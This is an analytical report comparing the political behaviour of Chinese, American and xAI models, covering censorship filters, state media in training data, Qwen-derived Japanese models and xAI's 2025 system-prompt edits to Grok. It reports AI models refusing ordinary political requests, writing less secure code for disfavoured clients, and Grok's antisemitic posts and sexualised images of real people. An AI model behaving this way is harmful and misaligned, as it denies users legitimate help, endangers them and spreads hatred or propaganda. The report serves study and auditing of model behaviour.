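DeepSeek, which gets most of the attention, is not representative of Chinese models in general. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models will help spread foreign propaganda. To find out whether Chinese models declined because a request was for propaganda or because it was about China, they added two sets of 50 accurate claims. One set is harmless (for example, that France hosted the 2024 Olympics), and the other is critical of China (for example, that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests). They asked in English for social media posts about each claim, using four different wordings, and counted a post only if it kept the claim at full strength or exaggerated it. These are some of the 19 models they tested.

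| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 points |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

GLM 5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, complied with requests for posts critical of China more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's two models differ by 23 points, although they belong to the same generation.

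The drop in Kimi's compliance has two causes. A filter that Moonshot runs on its service blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China, and Quelle and colleagues counted these as refusals. Of the 145 prompts that got through, the model itself complied with about a third and declined or softened the rest.

A newer GLM model seems similarly frank. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation. Ozerov concluded that the common picture of Chinese models as impenetrably pro-Party is too simple.

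InfoOps Bench is entirely in English, and GLM 5.2 may be less frank in Chinese. An older GLM model was among the seven Chinese vision models in the study by Yang and colleagues, and all seven used more state-aligned framing in Chinese than either non-Chinese model did.

### Explanations other than regulation

Chinese web text, which Western models are also trained on, contains a lot of state media and lacks much of what censors have removed. Fortune (2026) reports on research by Waight and colleagues showing that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3 to nearly 10 percent. Training data therefore explains well why even American and French vision models drifted towards the official line in Chinese, but it doesn't explain the results of the city-name experiment well, because that experiment was in English. A model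 trained on too little text about petitions in China would probably write a bad plan for one. There is no obvious reason it would decline, particularly when it could reuse its plan for Canada.

Market demand doesn't explain the results much better. Patriotic users might enjoy flattering answers about their government, but they would hardly want a chatbot that won't help them organise support for it. Pan and Xu also argue that differences in commercial aims or technical resources should affect answers on harmless topics too, but they found much smaller gaps there. Still, the effects of demand and law are hard to separate in China, because a company can't offer an uncensored chatbot there to see how many people would prefer it.

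General caution is the easiest explanation to reject. The experiment with city names counts against it, and some Chinese models aren't very careful about other risks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more readily than American models, and that the other Chinese models it tested answered even more of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop software for breaking into computers. The same model wrote only a quarter of the requested posts criticising China.

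Regulation explains more of this evidence than the other explanations do. Chinese models are most restrictive on the political subjects that the Interim Measures single out. Moonshot's filter is especially strong evidence, since a company has to build such a filter on purpose. But regulation can't explain the difference between DeepSeek and Z.ai, which operate under the same rules. The law seems to make certain topics risky and leave each company to decide how much risk to take on them.

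GLM also weakens the comparison of release dates in Pan and Xu's study. ChatGLM, the model that refused least in 2023, belongs to the same line. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, almost three years after the Measures took effect, and still restricted criticism of China very little in English. ChatGLM's low refusal rate may therefore have had more to do with its developer than its release date.

### A local exception with uneven edges

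InfoOps Bench shows most clearly how narrow the difference is. On average, its four Chinese models wrote 95 percent of the harmless posts requested, and the other fifteen models wrote 91 percent. For claims critical of China, the averages were 44 and 84 percent. The Chinese models also differed more from each other on the critical claims, where any two were on average about 40 points apart, compared with about 6 on harmless ones. The difference seems limited to claims critical of China rather than part of a general split between Chinese and other models, although harmless facts about the Olympics are an easy test of agreement.

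Harder tests outside Chinese politics gave similar results. DeepSeek was close to most Western models on Swedish election issues. In *Hawkish AI?*, a study for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios. The models didn't divide by country on whether to escalate. DeepSeek favoured escalation more than GPT-4o did, but so did Gemini and a small Llama model, and all three were similar to Alibaba's Qwen2.

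The exception extends somewhat beyond China's domestic politics. Jamestown Foundation cites European assessments in which leading Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In an audit, Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war, and DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, from underreportedchina, reports that several of DeepSeek's answers in Russian repeated Kremlin talking points or misleading details. Seven questions are very few, and a model could pick up Kremlin talking points from Russian websites even without Chinese regulation.

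Odd refusals and phrases also appear on topics that have little to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, describes research that found Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers on non-political subjects. These cases are too scattered to amount to a separate set of norms, but they suggest that companies have trouble confining a restriction to its intended topics.

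Researchers found this exception in models from 2023, 2025 and 2026. No one knows whether it is growing, because each study used different questions and models.

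## Whether Chinese restrictions stay in China

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, but people elsewhere still get some of the same refusals and official phrases. This can happen in four ways.

| Route | Do filters travel? | Does trained behaviour travel? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses the Chinese company's own chatbot or API | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else runs the published weights | No | Yes |
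| Someone else retrains the weights first | No | Partly, depending on the retraining |
| Chinese state media gets into another company's training data | No | No, but that company's model can learn the same slant |

### The chatbot and its weights

Chinese companies filter answers for foreign users too, although the Measures don't require it. All the blocking that Ablove and colleagues recorded happened in tests from outside mainland China. Running one service for everyone is presumably simpler than maintaining a separate, unfiltered one for foreign users.

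A business that uses a Chinese company's API may run into the same filters. In May 2025 SpeechMap, a public research project, got many error messages from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and interpreted them as a sign of extra censorship on the API, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026).

Published weights include only the restrictions trained into the model. R1dacted, a study cited by CEIAS, found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 when researchers ran the weights locally. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models refused requests about China more often than the same requests about other places. SpeechMap found the open Qwen3 models most restrictive in Chinese, somewhat restrictive in English and inconsistent in Finnish.

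A system prompt can weaken these restrictions. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally gave less pro-China answers when the system prompt stated that a company in the United States was using them.

Some foreign users get Beijing's views when they ask about their own countries. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics such as press freedom, Kimi gave answers like this about a third of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about a quarter, whichever country the question named. Questions about food and geography did not produce such answers, except when they concerned Taiwan.

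Z.ai's GLM-5 did this in 8 percent of its English answers on the ten most sensitive topics and in 62 percent of its Chinese ones. GLM models' English answers are therefore a poor guide to how frankly they answer in Chinese.

The CEIAS study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline, which attributes the effect to Chinese rules. CEIAS asked each question once in each language, had Claude score the answers and included no non-Chinese model for comparison. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, which may add their own system prompts or run altered versions of the models. The study shows what a developer using OpenRouter might have received that month, but it can't show whether filters, system prompts or the models' weights caused the effect.

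### Japanese models built on Qwen

Many companies retrain a Chinese model before they use it. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) counted 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. Qwen was popular because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. A company typically continues pretraining the model on Japanese text and often fine-tunes it afterwards.

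Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these models, all based on Qwen, without naming them, and compared them with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. The 300 questions covered subversion, national security and separatism. They came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the national safety requirements. One question asked how to depict the Party's corruption without directly criticising its leaders.

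The researchers asked every question in simplified Chinese and searched the answers for set phrases. They counted phrases such as "cannot answer" as refusals and phrases such as "as an AI language model" as reservations.

| Models | Refusals or reservations |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% on average |
| Japanese model A | 0% |
| Japanese model B | 0% |
| Japanese model C | 11.0% |
| Japanese model D | 35.7% |
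| 4 Llama models | 5.8% on average |

The count for model C proves little, because Llama 2 13B also refused or hedged on 21.3 percent of the questions. Many of the questions ask for help with things like spreading false information, which an American developer might also want a model to decline. The wording of the answers is better evidence, because a Japanese company would have had no obvious reason to teach its model some of the phrases. Model C described Taiwan as "an inseparable part of China", and model D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive".

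Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and found the same reduction, so Models A and B seem to have lost most of this behaviour. The researchers couldn't identify what caused the difference, because all four models had received further pretraining on Japanese text.

Even model D had probably changed somewhat. The test's seven Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters refused or hedged on 44.7 to 67.0 percent of the questions. But the Japanese models are anonymous, so nobody can compare each one with the Qwen model it came from.

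Japanese customers may see less of this than the test suggests, since they mostly write in Japanese. They may also not know that their chatbot is derived from a Chinese model. Some of the 19 models appear as "domestic base models" in a Japanese government programme.

### Versions retrained to answer political questions

Other companies have tried to remove the restrictions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes altered Qwen models that two more companies released in October 2026.

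Interpretic AI's altered version of Qwen3.8-27B answers political questions in Chinese. The company tested the original and altered models on Pan and Xu's questions and used a language model to judge the answers. The judge flagged censorship in 98 of the original model's answers to 113 sensitive questions and in 4 of the altered model's. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. A model that has learned little about an imprisoned journalist, for example, may make up facts when it no longer refuses to answer.

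The company Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that writes code. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers judged censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent.

Both companies measured their own products, and each benefits from reporting a large improvement. Ozerov tested other retrained versions of Qwen, released earlier, and found that some were less pro-China than the original, but that the original's lean could "still creep out". Retraining can evidently remove most of the restrictions, but a company has to want to remove them and then check in several languages that it has succeeded, and a company that uses Qwen to sort support tickets has little reason to do either.

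### State media in other companies' training data

Chinese state media can also influence models that are not derived from Chinese ones. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for five-word sequences that also appear in state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

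A developer couldn't remove this material just by excluding state newspapers' websites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same wording spreads through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

American companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested several GPT and Claude models for traces of state media. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase and checked whether it supplied the second half. The models sometimes did, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text. This suggests that the material was in the models' training data, but not that it changed their answers.

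To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues gave additional pretraining to Llama 2 13B, chosen because its original training data included very little Chinese state media, if any. After only 6,400 state-media documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so the change didn't come merely from training on more Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that after 64,000 documents, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had described it as an autocracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

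The experiment shows that state media can cause such a change, but not how large the change is in a commercial model. Llama 2 is old and small, and its training on the documents was concentrated at the end. A commercial model is trained on them mixed with a vast amount of other text and then goes through extensive post-training.

The researchers therefore put the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions to commercial models in both languages. An AI judge compared the two answers.

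| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |

Nine human annotators, who didn't know which language each answer came from, chose the answer from Chinese in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. Language made little difference in countries with the freest press.

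This pattern across countries is a correlation, and training data isn't the only possible cause. Ozerov suggests that a model may use the language of a question to infer where the user lives, then answer from that country's perspective. Some models in that test became more favourable to China when the system prompt placed them at a company in mainland China, even though their training data hadn't changed. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model has to learn a country's perspective from its training data.

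The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur.

If this route has a substantial effect, it makes Western models more like Chinese ones and moves the average position on Chinese politics towards Beijing's. Chinese law makes Chinese models differ from the rest on these subjects, but Chinese control of the media moves the rest some way towards them, mainly in Chinese-language answers.

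There is some evidence that the gap between models' Chinese and English answers has widened. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024, and Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, repeated the main ones on current models. On the blog solomonmg, Messing reports that every current model was still more pro-government in Chinese than in English, and that newer models tended to be even more so. But the test compares a model's Chinese answers with its own English ones, so the gap could also grow if the English answers became more critical. The new analysis also differed from the original by leaving out questions that a model had refused in either language, according to *Model Audit*, a page about the repeat study.

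The convergence is also far from complete. In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

American models sometimes refuse political requests as though a foreign country's speech laws applied to the user. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, nearly all of them American. Osmonbekov reports that they refused 34 percent of requests for criticism of governments in countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14 percent for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so American developers can avoid these refusals.

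### How widely foreign firms use Chinese weights

Alibaba's Qwen is one of the most popular starting points for other companies' models. It was the base of 39 percent of the fine-tuned models developers created on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. Ito and Takaguchi counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by August 2025. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported over 3 billion downloads of Qwen by October 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times.

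Congressional investigators published the best details about American firms' use of Chinese models on November 20, 2026. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and they summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely firms use these models.

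The report has a clear political purpose. Its sponsors, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and on homeland security. Their April announcement of the inquiry, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), already called the products "Chinese Communist AI models" and described them as a threat to critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work.

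The usage figures are more trustworthy than the framing, because they come from the companies, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate their reliance on China to a hostile committee. The claims about danger are harder to check because they rest partly on classified briefings. Political answers are not the report's main concern, since only the last of the five findings that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists deals with how the models behave, and that finding also covers security. The other four concern adoption, price, Beijing's strategy and the copying of American models, which would if anything make Chinese models more like American ones.

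Beijing could restrict the release of open-weight models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI development but also for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. A ban on new releases wouldn't remove the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Whether it matters for code or customer service

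Most companies that use Chinese models seldom need them to discuss Chinese politics. A model that refuses to describe the Tiananmen Square massacre can still summarise a complaint about a broken shower. Using a model as an agent may reduce the problem further. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside coding-agent software, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often.

The restrictions are more likely to cause problems in customer service for travellers. When CEIAS asked a Qwen model about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began with a statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". The model answered 97.5 percent of the questions about Taiwan in this way. Airbnb's customised versions may well behave differently, but a travel company has good reason to test them on Taiwan. It should test American models too, because Ozerov found official Chinese terminology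 for Taiwan in the output of OpenAI's latest image model.

A political reference in the instructions might make the code a model writes less secure. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same web application repeatedly, changing only the client's name. Standard attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

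These gaps are probably larger than a typical company would see. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from eleven because it showed the most obvious gap, and deliberately used extreme clients. It couldn't tell whether anyone had created the gaps on purpose. After Hirundo altered the model, these gaps were no longer statistically significant, but another gap, between the American contractor and the neutral client, remained.

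CEIAS reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, and mentioning a sensitive subject such as Tibet raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 percent. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the effect is less likely to be an accident of Hirundo's chosen task. Even so, most of the flaws appeared without any political trigger. Code review careful enough to catch those should also catch many of the others, and a company that skips review risks security flaws whoever its client is.

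The restrictions matter much more in products that answer the public's questions about history, news or foreign affairs. A school that buys a homework assistant may not learn that it runs on Qwen, because a developer can rename the model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

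## Grok's attempt to differ by design

Musk wants Grok to answer political questions differently from its rivals, though no law requires it to. xAI can rewrite the system prompt overnight when he complains about an answer, and it did so repeatedly in 2025. Grok's answers changed, but some moved left and others embarrassed the company.

### What Musk wanted to change

Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He says the goal is a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot. This goal covers at least three aims that a developer could pursue separately: fewer refusals, different political positions and different trusted sources.

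Grok differs most clearly from other chatbots in what it refuses. When xAI launched it in November 2023, the company promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other chatbots rejected. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested whether models would give voting recommendations to people who described their politics. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 6.7 percent of the time, less often than any other model tested, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7 percent of the time. Grok has also complied with requests that nearly everyone would want a chatbot to refuse. Around New Year 2026, it produced images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down, as Masnick and Bode describe on the blog Techdirt.

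Musk also wanted Grok to take different positions from its rivals, and he blamed its existing positions partly on its sources. He complained that it relied on outlets such as Rolling Stone and the liberal watchdog Media Matters, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

Complaints about Grok's sources were often objections to its positions. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Grok might well have reached the same conclusion with better sources, and Musk would presumably still have disliked it.

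### The prompts of 2025

The first known attempt to steer Grok was an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. X users found it in February 2025 by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asking about its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had made the change, said Musk had played no part in it and announced that xAI had reversed it.

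In mid-May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reports that xAI never published the altered prompt.

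*xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the first published instructions included "You are extremely skeptical". They also included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The same word appears in the prompt, but that doesn't prove the instruction caused the answer.

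Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", which went further than its instruction in the May prompt to think before trusting the media. xAI also told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

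On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism. xAI temporarily took Grok offline and edited the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use, so that it no longer permitted politically incorrect claims.

After testing the prompt piece by piece, the company later blamed three other lines, which told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply "just like a human" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Together they led Grok to echo and reinforce any hatred already in a conversation. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. He had blamed the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness. Because the published prompts were incomplete, they had pointed outsiders towards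 the wrong explanation.

Grok 4 came out a day after the antisemitic posts. A copy of its prompt that Willison posted as simonw (2025) shows that both of the July 4 instructions were still there. The prompt also instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Users then noticed Grok searching X for Musk's opinions. When one user asked it to choose between Israel and Palestine in one word, Grok went through Musk's posts before replying, according to SpaceDaily. Grok didn't mention Musk in most of the tests that the news agency AFP ran, and The Decoder noted that he didn't come up when someone asked about the best type of mango.

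The prompt did not instruct Grok to consult Musk's views. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked up what its maker thought. On July 15 the company said it had added an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

The version of Grok on X got new instructions on July 11, including not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Four days later, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims. A later, milder prompt, which Khetan and Khetan quote, let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

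Grok's current instructions are less clear. By late April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published its chat products' prompts. In October 2026 the research and design studio Convovo found about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of words, in a request to Grok 4.7, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). That would be around 900 English words. The researchers couldn't read or remove the extra text, which may have contained hidden instructions.

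Outsiders can sometimes detect a new prompt without seeing it. Kröger and Barkett ask a model the same questions on two occasions, convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and test whether the two sets differ more than chance would allow. They tried this on Grok 4 with its real prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour conservative Christianity. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons that involved one and gave no false positives in the other 13. But even a typing error in a prompt can produce a positive result, and the result doesn't show which way the answers have shifted.

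### Rerunning the old prompts

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper's reporters measured the direction in which Grok's answers had shifted by putting 41 political questions to it through its API. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. API customers can write their own system prompts, so the reporters could supply the ones xAI had used on different dates.

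One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it replied that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the 41 questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article that FlowingData quotes. These figures don't measure how far each answer moved, so Grok's average shift can't be calculated from them.

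Grok's answers changed direction between May and July. The first update after the antisemitic posts shifted them significantly to the left, and xAI reversed the shift within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

This test is better evidence about the prompts than a simple comparison of Grok's answers in May and July would be. Between two dates, a company may retrain the model as well as rewrite the prompt. Let A(w, p) be the average answer of a model with weights w and system prompt p. If the company changes both, the change that users see has two parts:

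A(w₂, p₂) − A(w₁, p₁) = [A(w₁, p₂) − A(w₁, p₁)] + [A(w₂, p₂) − A(w₁, p₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt on the old model, and the second is the effect of retraining. The Times used the same model and questions and changed only the prompt, so any difference between the answers must have come from the prompt or from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the Times examined thousands of answers, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

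The test can't show whether xAI was also changing Grok's politics through training. The same prompt might affect a newer model differently. An API test with a list of questions leaves out the surrounding conversation and search results, which Grok reads before it answers on X.

xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its editorial instructions, and the Times found that this "Unprompted Grok" gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. In mid-2025, most of what made the public Grok politically unusual seems to have come from a few lines of instructions rather than from its training.

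That may no longer be true. In the 2026 Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues found that Grok differed most from its rivals on migration, crime and gender. These are social issues, on which the 2025 prompts had mostly failed to push it to the right. xAI may have retrained the model since, or it may now add instructions that API customers can't see. The two studies also asked different questions in different countries, which could explain part of the contrast.

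### Why the difference is hard to control

A system prompt accompanies every request, so an instruction about one subject can affect conversations about any other. The "white genocide" change concerned a single topic, yet Grok raised that topic in an answer about baseball. Broad instructions are riskier because they don't name a topic. A developer who tells a model not to fear offending people may be thinking of jokes about pronouns, but the model has to infer the limit.

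The result also depends on the model's training. The software developer Ian Bicking objected to blaming the antisemitic posts on a prompt, arguing that small prompt changes can't push other models into Nazism. Willison took this to mean xAI had a much looser approach to safety than other companies. On this view, the prompt set off behaviour that better training would have prevented, and xAI's willingness to let Grok say more made the effects of its political instructions harder to control.

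Training could in principle change Grok's politics more evenly, but it requires a great deal of text, and much of the text available to xAI is also used by its rivals. xAI can add posts from X, which already formed part of Grok's training data. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies included claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training on such replies would make a model more distinctive but less accurate.

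Grok became more distinctive on climate change in 2025. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Scientific American (*Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*) that the third version of Grok promoted fringe views in a way that earlier versions hadn't. Grok attributed the change to xAI's efforts to make it "politically neutral". A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, since it may be repeating news reports, but the explanation is plausible because a model can become less accurate on factual questions if its developer treats the midpoint between two camps as neutral.

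xAI has also learned from a rival's models. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this and then, when pressed, said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He added that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. He didn't say how much xAI had copied or for which skills. If it used OpenAI's answers only to teach Grok mathematics, few political norms would have come with them.

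In October 2026, Musk said that xAI's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, made by xAI's competitor Anthropic, along with Midjourney for images and Suno for music (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). He said the bot would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". If the bot sends a task to Claude, users will get Claude's refusals and defaults under Grok's name.

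### Perhaps xAI wanted only a modest difference

xAI may have chosen to keep Grok fairly close to its rivals, rather than trying to make it very different and failing, as the argument so far assumes. The company's stated goal is neutrality, not conservatism, and the later prompt told Grok to seek a non-partisan view even when a user demanded a partisan one. In October 2026 Grok's consumer app and ChatGPT both refused to tell Convovo's researchers whom to vote for. xAI also has a commercial reason for restraint, because businesses buy access to the model. Willison told the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises like it turning into 'mechaHitler'".

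This explains the version for businesses better than the one on X. Musk publicly complained that the X version was too "woke" and wrote in July 2025 that he was "working on fixing" it. He probably wouldn't have done so if it already behaved as he wanted. xAI also changed the prompts and reversed the changes within days, which it would have had little reason to do if it had settled on a modest difference.

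Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, was more open about wanting a conservative chatbot, and built Arya for users who share its politics. Arya rated Republicans far above Democrats in the Brookings tests, but its quiz answers were erratic. In the Washington Post's test, both Arya and Grok leaned left more often than not. Gab evidently wanted more than a modest difference, so its trouble with Arya supports the view that such differences are hard to build. But Gab is a small company and may be less skilled at post-training, in which case Arya would be a poor guide to what xAI could do.

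### Why studies disagree about Grok's lean

Vlahos and colleagues call the evidence on Grok's politics mixed and cite three studies. David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) placed Grok in the left-leaning majority of models. Khetan and Khetan found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Kennedy and colleagues' *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) found it was the most ideologically expressive of nine models, meaning it took sides most strongly, regardless of which side.

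Newer tests have produced conflicting results. The conservative website PJ Media (2025) reported that Grok recommended a straight Democratic ticket when users showed it a sample ballot from Virginia. The testing company Vetto held long conversations with five models in 54 scenarios and ranked Grok 4.3 the most neutral. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections, and Grok usually chose the Republican.

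| Test | Grok's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, 2024 | Political orientation tests | Left of centre |
| Khetan and Khetan | Role-play in 20 political scenarios | Slightly right of centre, not statistically significant |
| PJ Media | Recommend votes on a sample ballot | Democratic |
| Vetto | Stay neutral in long conversations | Passed 72%, the best of five models |
| Convovo, with web search | Name one candidate | Republican in 92% of answers |
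| Convovo, without web search | Name one candidate in 30 races | Refused 27 times, chose the Democrat 3 times |

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of Grok. Rozado's study appeared in July 2024, a year before the July 2025 prompts, so it can't contradict a finding about Grok in 2026. The sample ballots date from November 2025, and only a few people posted screenshots.

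Another source of disagreement is the choice of centre. Khetan and Khetan gave Grok an average score of −7.8, where negative scores are on the right, but its scores varied widely across the 20 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8. The standard error is therefore 30.8/√20, or about 6.9, so the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from −22 to +7. Because that range includes zero, the study doesn't show that Grok is right of centre, only that it is to the right of the other models, which all average 24.8 or higher.

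Even zero may be the wrong centre, since the study's AI judges scored a balanced text at 15.5. If 15.5 is the real midpoint, Grok is 23 points to the right of it and the other seven models are 9 to 23 points to the left. Grok would then have a clear conservative lean, about as strong as the liberal lean of the most left-wing model. One text is weak evidence for a new midpoint, but the result shows how much the models' measured lean depends on the midpoint researchers choose.

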